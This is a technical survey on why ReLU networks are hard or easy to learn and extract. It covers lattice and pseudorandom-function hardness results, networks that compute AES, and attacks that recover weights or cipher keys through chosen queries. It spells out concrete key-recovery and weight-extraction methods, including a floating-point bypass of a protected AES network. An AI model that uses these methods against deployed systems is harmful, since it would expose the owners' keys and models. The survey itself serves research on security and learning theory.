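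Neither lift depends much on the Gaussian distribution. Chen and colleagues note that theirs works for any distribution with independent coordinates that are symmetric and not too concentrated. Real data such as photographs do not fit this description, and many researchers suppose that such data lie near a low-dimensional surface. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) shows that this alone does not make learning easy. A gently curving line can wind through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube, so a function on bits that is hard to learn stays hard to learn along the line. If polynomially many samples can cover the surface, however, a learner can interpolate between them. Kiani and colleagues suspect that real data fall somewhere between these two cases.

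### How good are the assumptions?

Cryptographers' confidence in LWR comes mostly from learning with errors, which uses random noise instead of rounding and is as hard as worst-case lattice problems even when q is polynomial in n. Adding small noise to w·x before rounding doesn't change the result unless w·x lies close to the boundary between two groups. If the noise is at most B, this happens with probability around 2Bp/q per example. Boundary cases are therefore rare across m examples only if q is well above mBp, and the best reduction that Chen and colleagues cite requires q to be at least on the order of mBp.

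For a fixed polynomial q, the reduction therefore proves LWR hard only against learners that use a limited number of examples. The theorem about networks has to cover learners that use any polynomial number of examples, so Chen and colleagues had to assume that LWR stays hard for those learners too. Several proposed encryption schemes rely on the same conjecture.

*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, November 2026) closed this gap for a different rounding function. Each input is a random matrix M with d rows, and multiplying it by the secret vector s gives d inner products modulo q. The function mixes these with a fixed integer matrix, divides each result by q, rounds down, and adds up the rounded numbers modulo q. Qian proved that if worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, the function's labels look random to any efficient algorithm, however many random examples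 it uses. The proofs of the main theorems were checked in Lean. A ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute the function, so these networks are hard to learn from noise-free examples drawn uniformly from a finite grid, even for a quantum learner. The original lift should extend the result to Gaussian inputs by adding two more hidden layers.

Daniely and Vardi had used an assumption about local pseudorandom generators, which does not involve lattices. Such a generator stretches n secret bits into n^s bits, where s is a constant above 1. Each output bit comes from applying the same rule to a constant number of secret bits, at randomly chosen, public positions. One candidate rule computes the majority value of some of these bits, then takes the exclusive-or of that value and the remaining bits. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the output from random bits with an advantage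 above 1/3.

To turn this into a learning problem, Daniely and Vardi make the list of positions the input and the output bit the label, with the secret bits built into the network's weights. Most random inputs do not encode a valid list of positions. The reduction gives those a fixed label, and replaces the valid ones with examples from the generator. The result is that no efficient algorithm learns networks with three hidden layers on Gaussian inputs, even when the number of hidden neurons is only n^ε for a small constant ε. (Daniely and Vardi call these depth-3 networks, but the output neuron also has a ReLU, which makes three layers of ReLUs.)

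The two assumptions are very different but lead to similar conclusions, which is reassuring. Local generators have survived the known families of attacks, but their security, unlike that of Qian's function, does not follow from the worst-case hardness of a well-studied problem. However, the proof requires them to resist only polynomial-time algorithms, while the two-layer theorem requires LWR to also resist algorithms that take slightly longer.

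### The boundary at one hidden layer

These results leave out networks with one hidden layer on Gaussian inputs. In 2022, every algorithm known to run in time polynomial in all the relevant quantities needed extra conditions on the weights, for instance that the neurons' weight vectors be linearly independent. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the question was open even for positive combinations of ReLUs,

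f(x) = Σ βᵢ max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩), with every βᵢ ≥ 0.

Two papers settled this case in October 2026. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) compares its algorithm's running time with those of earlier algorithms, in terms of the number of neurons k and the desired error ε.

| Year | Running time |
|---|---|
| 2020 | poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²) |
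| 2020 | poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^O(log² k) |
| 2025 | poly(d, k) · 2^poly(1/ε) |
| 2026 | poly(d, k, 1/ε) |

The method relies on averages. Multiplying the labels by suitable polynomials of the inputs and averaging gives the learner an estimate of the matrix

Σ βᵢ |⟨wᵢ, u⟩|^(2r) wᵢwᵢᵀ,

up to a known factor, for any probe vector u and power r it chooses. If u happens to line up slightly better with w₁ than with the other weight vectors, a high power makes the first term dominate, and the matrix's leading eigenvector points roughly along w₁. Vectors close to w₁ do no harm, because their terms reinforce it. The learner tries many random probes, refines the resulting directions, throws out the ones that match no neuron, and fits the coefficients by regression.

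A random u makes the inner products small, so high powers of them become smaller than the estimation error. Diakonikolas and colleagues reduce that error by using probe vectors with complex entries. *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the same class that also works when no such network fits the labels exactly. In that case, its error can exceed that of the best network by a factor that grows roughly as k³.

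Positive coefficients keep the terms of the matrix from cancelling. They also rule out the hard functions described so far. A positive combination of ReLUs is convex, so its graph can bend only upwards, whereas the staircase for LWR and the wave of a periodic neuron must go up and down many times. The new algorithm can run on correlational statistical queries alone, so known lower bounds for those queries prevent it from extending directly to coefficients of both signs. For general coefficients without biases or noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues list as an open problem whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists.

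*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) proves a hardness result for networks with biases, when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels have independent Gaussian noise whose size is any inverse polynomial in d. An efficient algorithm that beat the best constant guess even slightly would solve the same lattice problem as for the noisy cosine neuron. The proof applies to networks with only slightly more than √(d log d) neurons.

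The proof improves on the hardness result for the noisy cosine neuron in two ways. The reduction by Song and colleagues left label errors that depended on the input in a complicated way, and it bounded only their size. Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise that is small but much larger than these errors, so the total is almost indistinguishable from pure Gaussian noise. They also replace the cosine with a triangle wave, which a ReLU network can match exactly on a bounded interval instead of approximating. Matching it from −R to R takes 4R + 2 neurons. With d = 100 and frequency γ = 20, a network with 402 neurons matches the wave exactly out to five standard deviations, a range that includes all but about one in two million inputs.

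Reducing the noise does not help a learner much. Li and colleagues show that even an efficient algorithm that tolerates only noise of size exp(−d^c), for some c below 1/2, would be a major breakthrough on lattice problems. This supports part of Song and colleagues' conjecture, which covers every c below 1.

If the labels are noise-free and the outputs have enough digits, the LLL method should recover w from these same networks, because a triangle wave, like the cosine, determines γ⟨w, x⟩ up to an unknown sign and an unknown integer. It is not known whether there is some other one-hidden-layer network that no efficient algorithm can learn from noise-free labels.

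### Recovering an LWR secret with chosen inputs

All of these theorems assume random inputs. An attacker who can choose the inputs can recover an LWR secret one coordinate at a time. The following attack is not from the literature, but it needs only the definition of the LWR function.

The attacker queries inputs that are zero except for a number c in position i. The inner product is then cwᵢ, and the label shows which group cwᵢ mod q belongs to. Doubling c after each query progressively narrows down wᵢ. This table shows the attack on the first coordinate, again with q = 23, p = 4 and the secret (13, 6). The attacker sees only the third column and works out the fourth.

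| c | 13c mod 23 | Label × 4 | Remaining candidates for w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 9 to 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 13, 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 13 |

The same three queries in the second position return 1, 2 and 0, which narrow the candidates to 3–8, then 5–7, then 6. Six queries recover the whole secret. Some values need a fourth query, with c = 8, because the values 11 and 12 give the same labels for the first three.

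The method works whenever p is at least 3. Suppose the remainders are arranged in a circle and δ is the shorter distance around it between two candidates. Each group is an arc shorter than q/p, so if both candidates give the same label for c = 1, δ is less than q/p. If they also give the same label for c = 2, their doubled values are less than q/p apart. These values are 2δ apart in one direction and q − 2δ in the other. The second distance is more than q − 2q/p, which is at least q/p because p is at least 3, so 2δ must be less than q/p. Each further doubling halves the bound on δ in the same way, until δ is less than 1 and the candidates are equal. This takes about log₂(q/p) + 1 queries per coordinate. For n = 500, q = 8,191 and p = 1,024, the total is 2,000 queries.

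Neither lift prevents the attack. With the original lift, the attacker places every coordinate of z well away from the ramps, where the penalty is zero and the network returns f_w(x). The two-layer version returns 0 at such points, so the attacker moves one coordinate slightly onto the edge of a ramp and divides the output by that coordinate's penalty, as in the parity version. Everything in the network except w is public, so an attacker who knows w can build a functionally equivalent copy.

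The other two constructions have the same weakness. In Qian's function, the attacker can choose M so that two neighbouring inner products are sᵢ and 2sᵢ modulo q and the rest are zero. The label then reveals whether sᵢ is above or below q/2, and doubling both entries reveals the next binary digit of sᵢ/q. For a local generator with the exclusive-or and majority rule, the attacker can change one position in the exclusive-or part. The output flips exactly when the old and new positions hold different secret bits, so about n queries leave only two candidates for the secret.

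Hardness from random examples therefore does not give hardness of extraction, even when it covers every efficient algorithm and rests on worst-case lattice problems.

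## Networks that compute a keyed cipher: hard even with chosen inputs

An attacker who can choose inputs breaks parities, cosine neurons and rounded inner products in the same way, by finding inputs at which the output depends on one small piece of the secret and recovering the secret piece by piece. Cryptographers know how to build functions without this weakness. A block cipher such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard) must keep its key secret even from an attacker who can have any message encrypted. A ReLU network can compute such a cipher on bits, but it also accepts other real-valued inputs, and its outputs on those must not reveal the key either.

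### Pseudorandom functions and Valiant's argument

A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a family of functions f_s, one for each secret key s, that map strings of d bits to a single bit. Anyone who has the key can compute f_s efficiently. The definition of security involves a program D, called a distinguisher, which queries an oracle on strings of its choice and can base each query on the earlier answers. The oracle contains either f_s for a random key s or a truly random function, which amounts to a fresh coin flip for every new string. The family is pseudorandom if, for every efficient D, the difference

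|Pr[D outputs 1 with f_s] − Pr[D outputs 1 with a random function]|

shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in d.

Leslie Valiant pointed out in his 1984 paper founding the modern theory of efficient learning that no efficient learner can learn such a function, even with chosen queries. The reduction is the same as for random examples, except that the distinguisher passes the learner's chosen queries to its own oracle. It then tests the learner's predictions on new random strings. If the oracle computes f_s, the predictions are right noticeably more than half the time. If it computes a random function, they are right only half the time, unless a test string matches one of the learner's queries. The chance of a match is about 2⁻¹⁰⁸ with 128-bit strings and a million queries. A few thousand tests of any useful learner would therefore distinguish f_s from a random function, which contradicts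 the definition of a PRF.

In the 1990s Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov used similar reasoning to show that Boolean formulas stay hard to learn with chosen queries, assuming that factoring or a related problem is hard. Kharitonov then extended the result to constant-depth circuits on uniformly random inputs.

### A PRF shallow enough for a small network

Moni Naor and Omer Reingold found a PRF in 1997 that needs very little depth. The key is a list of numbers a₀, a₁, …, a_d, and g is a public element of a group, for instance a number whose powers modulo a large prime run through a long cycle. On input x the function is

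F(x) = g^(a₀ · the product of those aᵢ with xᵢ = 1).

A last step condenses the result to one bit. One example uses powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps, and the key (3, 5, 7).

| Input | Exponent modulo 11 | F(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 · 5 → 4 | 16 |
| 01 | 3 · 7 → 10 | 12 |
| 11 | 3 · 5 · 7 → 6 | 18 |

If F were a parity, the last answer would be the sum of the other three. Here the four answers have the form h, hᵃ, hᵇ and hᵃᵇ, with h = 8, a = 5 and b = 7. The decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption is that, in a suitable large group, no efficient algorithm given the first three can tell hᵃᵇ from a random element of the group. In this small group it is easy, because trying powers of 8 shows that 8⁵ = 16, so a = 5 and the last answer must be 12⁵ = 18. Trying every power is infeasible in a group with 2²⁵⁶ elements. Naor and Reingold proved that if DDH holds,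 no efficient algorithm can distinguish F from a random function, even when it chooses its queries.

The function also suits neural networks, because circuits made of a few layers of threshold gates can compute it. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. If t is the number of inputs that are 1, the output is

max(0, t − k + 1) − max(0, t − k),

so two ReLUs replace one gate. The subtraction merges into the next layer's affine map, and a circuit with L layers of gates becomes a network with L hidden layers. Matthias Krause and Stefan Lucks later reduced the depth of the Diffie–Hellman function to four layers.

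Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen also published a lattice-based PRF in 2012, whose security follows from learning with errors. In one form, the input bits select which of several secret matrices to multiply together, and the function rounds the product. An attacker can double the input to an LWR function to expose the next digit of the secret, but nothing similar works when the input only selects matrices. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute this function too, but they need a greater depth.

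### The theorem for real-valued queries

Chen and colleagues turn these functions into networks that are hard to copy even when the learner can query their values at any real-valued input. They start from a PRF that ReLU networks with L hidden layers can compute on bits, and apply Daniely and Vardi's lift, which adds two more layers. They prove that no efficient algorithm with value queries can learn these networks to within a squared error of 1/16 on Gaussian inputs. The networks have six hidden layers under DDH and some larger constant number under learning with errors. As far as Chen and colleagues knew, this was the first hardness result for chosen queries over a continuous domain.

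The proof has to deal with a mismatch. The attacker can query any vector of real numbers, while the code-breaker who runs the attack has access only to an oracle for bit strings. The lift has just the property needed to bridge the gap:

f_lift(z) = ReLU(f_s(sign(z)) − bad(z)).

The penalty bad(z) is public, and sign(z) is a string of bits giving the signs of z's coordinates. To answer a query z, the code-breaker sends sign(z) to the oracle, subtracts the penalty from the reply and applies a ReLU. The three example queries below use δ = 0.01 and a key for which f_s(10) = f_s(01) = 1.

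| Attacker's query z | String sent to the oracle | Oracle's answer | Penalty | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −7) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−√2, 0.015) | 01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.004, −2) | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The returned values are exactly those of the network, to every decimal place. Each real-valued query costs the code-breaker one query on bits. An attack on the network is thus an attack on the PRF in disguise, and a successful copy gives predictions of f_s that Valiant's argument rules out. (If f_s can exceed 1 at fractional inputs, a proportionally larger penalty restores the formula.)

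An attacker who searches for critical points along a straight line, as the practical attacks do, finds long flat stretches. Near each place where a coordinate changes sign, an output of 1 ramps down to 0, and it may ramp up again beyond that place. The position of every ramp is public. The neurons that depend on the key also have boundaries, but inputs that cross them fall where the penalty has already forced the output to zero.

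A copy's error must be well above the 1/16 in the theorem. If an attacker cannot predict a bit at all, a guess g has an expected squared error of (g² + (1 − g)²)/2, which is at least 1/4. With δ = 1/(100d), the lifted network returns such a bit on about 98% of Gaussian inputs, so no efficient attacker can get the error much below 0.245. Returning 1/2 on every input already gives an error of at most 0.25.

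### From unlearnable functions to unextractable weights

Anyone who has a network's weights can use them to predict its output on new inputs. An efficient algorithm for recovering the weights would therefore be an efficient learner, which the theorem rules out. The theorem also rules out efficient algorithms that recover a permuted and rescaled version of the weights, a network with a different architecture, or a program that is not a network. The only restriction is that the copy must run efficiently without querying the original network. Servedio contrasts such "representation-independent" results with weaker ones that apply only to learners whose hypotheses take a particular form.

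The attacker may know the architecture, the lift, most of the weights and everything else about these networks except the key. The definition of a PRF uses a random key, so an efficient attack must fail on nearly all keys. The theorem also covers attackers who see only the predicted class. It assumes, however, that the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A theorem about queries can't rule out attacks that use other information, such as one by Batina and others, cited by Jagielski and colleagues, that reconstructed a network by measuring the power consumption of the microprocessor running it.

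Fewer than six hidden layers may be enough to make extraction hard. Provably efficient algorithms can extract networks with one hidden layer, so the minimum is more than one. Chen and colleagues link the exact minimum to an old open question in circuit complexity, whether three-layer threshold circuits can compute a PRF. In 2018, Dan Boneh and others proposed candidate PRFs for three-layer circuits that can also count modulo a fixed number, but these rest on newer and less tested assumptions.

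### Hardness that does not come from cryptography

With a 128-bit key, each answer from a PRF rules out about half of the remaining keys, so after somewhat more than 128 queries, only the right one is likely to be left. The attacker then has enough information to determine the weights but no feasible way to compute them.

The worst-case networks of Jagielski and colleagues return zero on all but a p⁻ᵏ fraction of inputs, so most queries reveal little information. Such a network can be built from tents, functions made of three ReLUs that equal 1 at a secret value of one coordinate and 0 at the other p − 1 values. A neuron in the second layer adds up k tents and subtracts k − 1, so it is active only if all k coordinates match their secret values. With two 8-bit pixels, the attacker must find one combination among 65,536, and each unsuccessful query rules out only one, even if the attacker has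 unlimited computing power. If P equaled NP, no PRF would be secure, but the pᵏ bound would still hold.

Bounds of this type are sensitive to which inputs the attacker may use. Shamir, in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk about joint work with three colleagues, gives an example with a single neuron:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

On bits, this "corner function" is 1 at 101 and 0 at the other seven strings. With n bits, an attacker who can query only bit strings needs on the order of 2ⁿ queries to find the corner where the function is 1, but n queries are enough if the attacker can query real numbers. The attacker starts at the centre of the cube, where every coordinate is 0.5, and adds n to one coordinate at a time. In the example, (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 2.5, which is positive, so the first bit of the corner is 1. The query (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) gives 0, so the second bit is 0. This trick fails on tents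 because they return to zero on both sides.

Jagielski and colleagues have a further result, about checking a copy instead of making one. Given the weights of two networks, it is NP-hard to decide whether they compute the same function. They prove it from the subset-sum problem: given some whole numbers aᵢ and a target T, do any of the numbers add up to T? The connection is easy to see in the network

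h(x) = max(0, ½ − |Σ aᵢxᵢ − T| − M Σ dist(xᵢ)),

where dist(xᵢ) is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and M is the largest of the aᵢ. ReLUs can compute all of this. The last term stops fractional inputs from hitting the target. With the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and T = 19, h equals ½ at the input 0101, since 5 + 14 = 19. With T = 20, no subset works and h is zero everywhere. Deciding whether h is equivalent to a network that always returns zero means solving the subset-sum problem.

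An attacker could therefore have the correct weights and be unable to prove it. This would hardly matter to a thief, who would be satisfied if the two networks agreed on a few thousand typical inputs. Jagielski and colleagues conclude only that any efficient attack that guarantees exact equivalence must assume that cases like these do not occur.

### AES inside a ReLU network

The lift is essential to the theorem because a network can compute a secure cipher perfectly on bits and still immediately reveal its key to someone who queries it with numbers between 0 and 1. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues demonstrated this with AES in *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026; a 2025 version was titled *How to Securely Implement Cryptography in Deep Neural Networks*). The paper studies networks that people deliberately equip with cryptography, for instance to decrypt an input or check that it is authorised,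 but its results also test in practice what the theorem requires.

AES encrypts 128 bits at a time over ten or more rounds. Each round combines the data with a round key using exclusive-or (XOR), replaces each byte according to a fixed table called the S-box, and mixes the bytes. Shamir recounts that several people had tried to train networks to do this by gradient descent on pairs of messages and ciphertexts, but the networks memorised their training examples and could not encrypt anything new. Valiant's argument predicts this failure if AES behaves like a PRF.

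Building the network by hand is straightforward, because sums of corner functions can reproduce any table. The S-box has eight output bits, each equal to 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 possible bytes, so it takes 8 × 128 = 1,024 neurons. An XOR gate takes two. For a message bit x and a key bit k,

XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x) = |x − k|.

| Query x | Gate's output if k = 0 | Gate's output if k = 1 |
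|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The first two rows show the gate computing XOR correctly, and they are all that an ordinary cryptanalyst could use. The attacker sees only the ciphertext, which is computed many layers after the gate, but can still tell whether k is 0 or 1. If k = 0, the gate outputs the same number for 0.1 and −0.1, so the two ciphertexts are identical. If k = 1, it outputs two different numbers, and the ciphertexts usually differ as well. The attacker can therefore recover the 128-bit key with two queries per bit, and adding rounds of encryption does not prevent this.

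An obvious response is to clamp each input to the range from 0 to 1, so that −0.1 becomes 0. Shamir describes an attack that gets past this. Suppose the S-box consists of corner functions steep enough to reach zero before the neighbouring corners. If the attacker nudges the input bits slightly away from 0 or 1, the output bits that equal 1 move, and those that equal 0 stay put. All eight stay put only when the S-box returns 00000000, which happens for a single input, 01010010. The attacker tries values for one byte of the message until nudging it leaves the ciphertext unchanged. If that happens at 11010110, the key byte is

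11010110 XOR 01010010 = 10000100.

There are 16 bytes with 256 values each, so the attacker needs at most 4,096 trials instead of a search through 2¹²⁸ keys. Gerault and colleagues had a 100% success rate against full AES-128 in their experiments, and evaluators for the Eurocrypt conference reproduced their results.

### The repair

Their remedy works for any cryptographic function and looks very much like the lift. It begins with a tighter clamp,

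STEP(x) = 3(max(0, x − ⅓) − max(0, x − ⅔)),

which is 0 below ⅓ and 1 above ⅔. Only inputs between those two numbers can now reach the cipher as fractions. To cover these, a second function forms a plateau over the danger zone:

RECT(x) = 3(max(0, x) − max(0, x − ⅓) − max(0, x − ⅔) + max(0, x − 1)).

It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ⅓, stays at 1 until ⅔, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The sum over all inputs is a penalty that is at least 1 whenever any input is in the danger zone and exactly 0 on genuine bits. The network clamps each output bit of the cipher, subtracts the penalty, and applies a ReLU. For a single XOR gate this gives

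max(0, STEP(|STEP(x) − k|) − RECT(x)).

| Query x | RECT(x) | Output if k = 0 | Output if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The table still reveals k, but only because a single XOR gate returns k on the ordinary bit query x = 0. The fractional queries reveal nothing more. For example, the attacker could get the row for 0.1 by querying 0 and subtracting 0.3 from the result. The same is true of every output bit in the full cipher, so an attacker can learn nothing from real-valued queries that they couldn't learn from bit queries, and AES protects against attacks that use bit queries. The repair adds a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs.

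Later work strengthened the attacks on both versions. In *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, Kim (2026) reports recovering the master key from unprotected networks in linear time for all three AES key sizes. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, however, Kim and Lee (2026) write that previously known attacks obtained only the first round key, which is the entire key for AES-128 but half of it for AES-256. They recover the second round key of AES-256 with about 2³⁹ (550 billion) queries.

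Their attack on the repaired network matters more here, because the repair has a security proof. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, which can break the formulas above. In 16-bit floating point, numbers near 300 are 0.25 apart. For x = 300, the computer rounds x − ⅓ to 299.75 and x − ⅔ to 299.25, so STEP(x) is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 instead of 1. The penalty is 3(300 − 299.75 − 299.25 + 299) = 0. A value that is not a bit therefore gets through the clamp without a penalty, and the first XOR gate outputs 1.5 or 0.5 depending on the key.

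Kim and Lee found an input that defeats the rounding step in each of four common number formats, including 64-bit, and used it to recover the first round key of AES-128 with 128 queries. Restricting every input to between 0 and 1 before the rounding step blocks the attack, but nobody has yet proved that the whole repaired network is secure in finite precision. The same caveat applies to Chen and colleagues' theorem, because its reduction reproduces the network's outputs over the real numbers, not a particular chip's rounding errors.

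### How firm are the assumptions?

No one has proved that AES is secure based on the hardness of a simpler problem. Confidence in it comes from decades of failed attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds, found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack did not affect any system in use. Full AES remains unbroken, and so does the repaired network, apart from the problem of finite precision.

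A large quantum computer could break DDH by using Shor's algorithm to find the exponents, so the theorem for six hidden layers covers only attackers without one. Learning with errors has no known weakness of this kind, and a structured version of it underlies the main quantum-resistant encryption standard from NIST, the US standards agency.

The older assumptions also became less certain against ordinary computers in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies say that their researchers separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rely on different principles. They do not name the algorithms, describe the methods, or say how much faster the new attacks are than earlier ones, so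 the statement alone is not enough to determine whether DDH still holds in any particular group.

*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the problem lies in elliptic-curve cryptography. That would cast doubt on DDH in elliptic-curve groups. But the shallow Naor–Reingold circuits use numbers modulo a prime, because threshold gates can multiply many integers in a few layers. A weakness specific to elliptic curves would therefore not affect the six-layer theorem, but a general method for finding exponents would undermine it.

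Lattice assumptions also came into question a few days earlier, when Anthropic released papers on lattice cryptography. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a theoretical quantum attack that only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses described in their joint statement are unrelated to this attack. A modest speed-up may force engineers to use longer keys, but the theorem based on learning with errors would fail only if someone found a polynomial-time attack.

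Both assumptions are needed only to keep the networks shallow. If depth may grow with the number of inputs, any one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs) is enough. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to build a PRF from a pseudorandom generator, and later work built such generators from arbitrary one-way functions. Circuits can compute the resulting PRF, ReLU networks can simulate those circuits, and the lift works at any depth. Secret-key encryption with short reusable keys and digital signatures both require one-way functions, so an efficient method of extracting every ReLU network would break every such scheme.

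## Shallow networks: recovery with a proof

The cipher networks of Chen and colleagues have at least six hidden layers. With a single hidden layer, an attacker who chooses inputs and reads exact outputs can recover the weights by comparing slopes. Take the network with two neurons again:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 max(0, x₁ + 3x₂) − 5 max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1).

### Reading a neuron's weights from a change of slope

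The attacker queries the network along the line (t, 2), where only x₁ changes. Two nearby queries give the output and its slope, which determine the formula for that stretch of the graph.

| t | Output | Slope | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | 7 | 2 | 12 + 2t |
| 5 | 2 | −3 | 17 − 3t |

The formulas in the top two rows agree at t = −6, and those in the bottom two rows agree at t = 1. Queries at these points return 0 and 14, as the formulas predict, so each interval almost certainly contains just one critical point. If the attacker had skipped the middle row, the other two formulas would have agreed only at t ≈ 5.67, which is outside the interval from −10 to 5. The attacker would have concluded that the interval contains at least two critical points and split it.

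Next, the attacker measures the slopes along both coordinates on either side of the critical point (1, 2). They are (2, 6) when x₁ is slightly below 1 and (−3, 11) when it is slightly above. The neuron with weights (1, 3) contributes (2, 6) on both sides, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts the first pair from the second. The difference, (−5, 5), is the other neuron's incoming weights, (1, −1), multiplied by its outgoing weight, −5. That neuron's boundary passes through (1, 2), so its bias multiplied by the same outgoing weight must be −5, which makes −5x₁ + 5x₂ − 5 zero there. In d dimensions, these measurements take about 2d queries per neuron.

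The attacker cannot tell from the difference which side of the boundary the neuron is active on, since max(0, s) and max(0, −s) bend by the same amount at s = 0. To find out, the attacker can move from (1, 2) in the direction (3, −1), which leaves the other neuron unchanged. The output stays at 14 after a step back to (0.7, 2.1) but falls to 12 after a step forward to (1.3, 1.9), so the neuron is active on the forward side.

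### Early results

Smitha Milli and three colleagues proved in 2019 that a procedure of this kind exactly recovers a network with one hidden layer if the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. Independence guarantees that, for each neuron, some input direction changes that neuron and no other. It also limits the network to at most d hidden neurons, where d is the input dimension.

In 1991, Eric Baum gave an algorithm that uses random examples and chosen queries to learn networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. He proved that it runs in polynomial time for networks with at most four hidden units. In 1994, Charles Fefferman proved that the function computed by a tanh network of any depth determines the network's architecture and weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. His theorem excludes certain degenerate weights and does not give an efficient algorithm.

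For ReLU networks, the function does not always determine the weights, even up to the usual symmetries. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that the function does determine, up to those symmetries. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, not weights. The paper also constructs an open set of weights for which no neuron is redundant, yet the weights can vary continuously, beyond the usual rescaling, without changing the function. These results do not address how much computation it takes to recover the weights. The outputs of a network that implements a cipher also determine its key, but computing the key from them is infeasible if the cipher is secure.

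### Any network with one hidden layer

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, did away with the independence condition. They consider networks of k neurons,

F(x) = Σ sᵢ max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − bᵢ), with every sᵢ = ±1,

whose weight vectors have length at most R and whose biases are at most B. Their algorithm outputs a network with one hidden layer and a mean squared error of at most ε on Gaussian inputs. The running time and the number of queries are polynomial in d, k, R, B and 1/ε. There may be more neurons than inputs, and neurons may nearly cancel one another.

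Cancellation is the main difficulty. Consider this function of one variable:

max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − c) − max(0, 2x − 2a − c).

The function is zero except between a and a + c, where it rises to c/2 and falls back to zero. An attacker who compares slopes at the ends and the middle of a long interval will usually find that all three are zero, and so has no reason to search either half. Only a query between a and a + c reveals the bump, and finding it takes on the order of 1/c queries.

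Because c can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of queries is enough to recover every network exactly. But an approximate copy can omit a narrow bump. With c = 0.001, omitting it adds less than 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to the mean squared error. If the bump were 30,000 times taller, omitting it could add about 0.03, so the running time has to depend on the size of the weights.

Chen, Klivans and Meka prove that critical points lie close together on a random line only when the network contains a cluster of similar neurons, and that a much smaller network can approximate such a cluster. Their algorithm therefore doesn't need to locate critical points. It cuts a random line into short, equal intervals, measures the network's affine formula at the midpoint of each, and treats the differences between these formulas as candidate neurons. Many candidates are useless, but some are close to a real neuron or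 can replace a cluster. Linear regression then finds a combination of the candidates that approximates F.

No comparable result is known for random examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the best known algorithm for networks with coefficients of both signs, even without biases, takes time (dk/ε)^O(k), which is exponential in the number of neurons. The staircase network for LWR shows how much the choice of inputs matters. It is believed to be hard to learn from random bit strings, but its neurons all share the incoming weights w, so an attacker who can query it on real-valued inputs can recover w, up to a scalar factor, from a single critical point.

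### How many queries it takes to find something

*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bump to prove that no finite set of fixed inputs identifies all ReLU networks. Two different bumps always fit between the inputs, so two different networks, each with three hidden neurons, return zero on all of them. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help here, because if every answer so far is zero, there is still room for a bump somewhere.

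Networks with analytic activations, such as tanh or the sigmoid, behave differently because an analytic function can't be zero on a whole interval and non-zero elsewhere on the line. For such a network with q parameters, Sarangi and colleagues prove that the outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the function, though computing it from those outputs may still be infeasible. They also prove an approximate result for ReLU networks with L layers and bounded weights. When the number of random inputs from a bounded region is on the order of Lq log q, any network of the same architecture that agrees with the original on all of them is probably close to it on average.

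Even a single ReLU can take many queries to find if it is rarely active. Suppose max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ − t) is non-zero on a fraction p of d-dimensional Gaussian inputs. An attacker needs about 1/p queries to find one active input, and then about d queries near it to work out w and t. With d = 1,000 and p = 0.001, this takes about 2,000 queries. An attacker with only random examples would need about a million to get 1,000 active ones.

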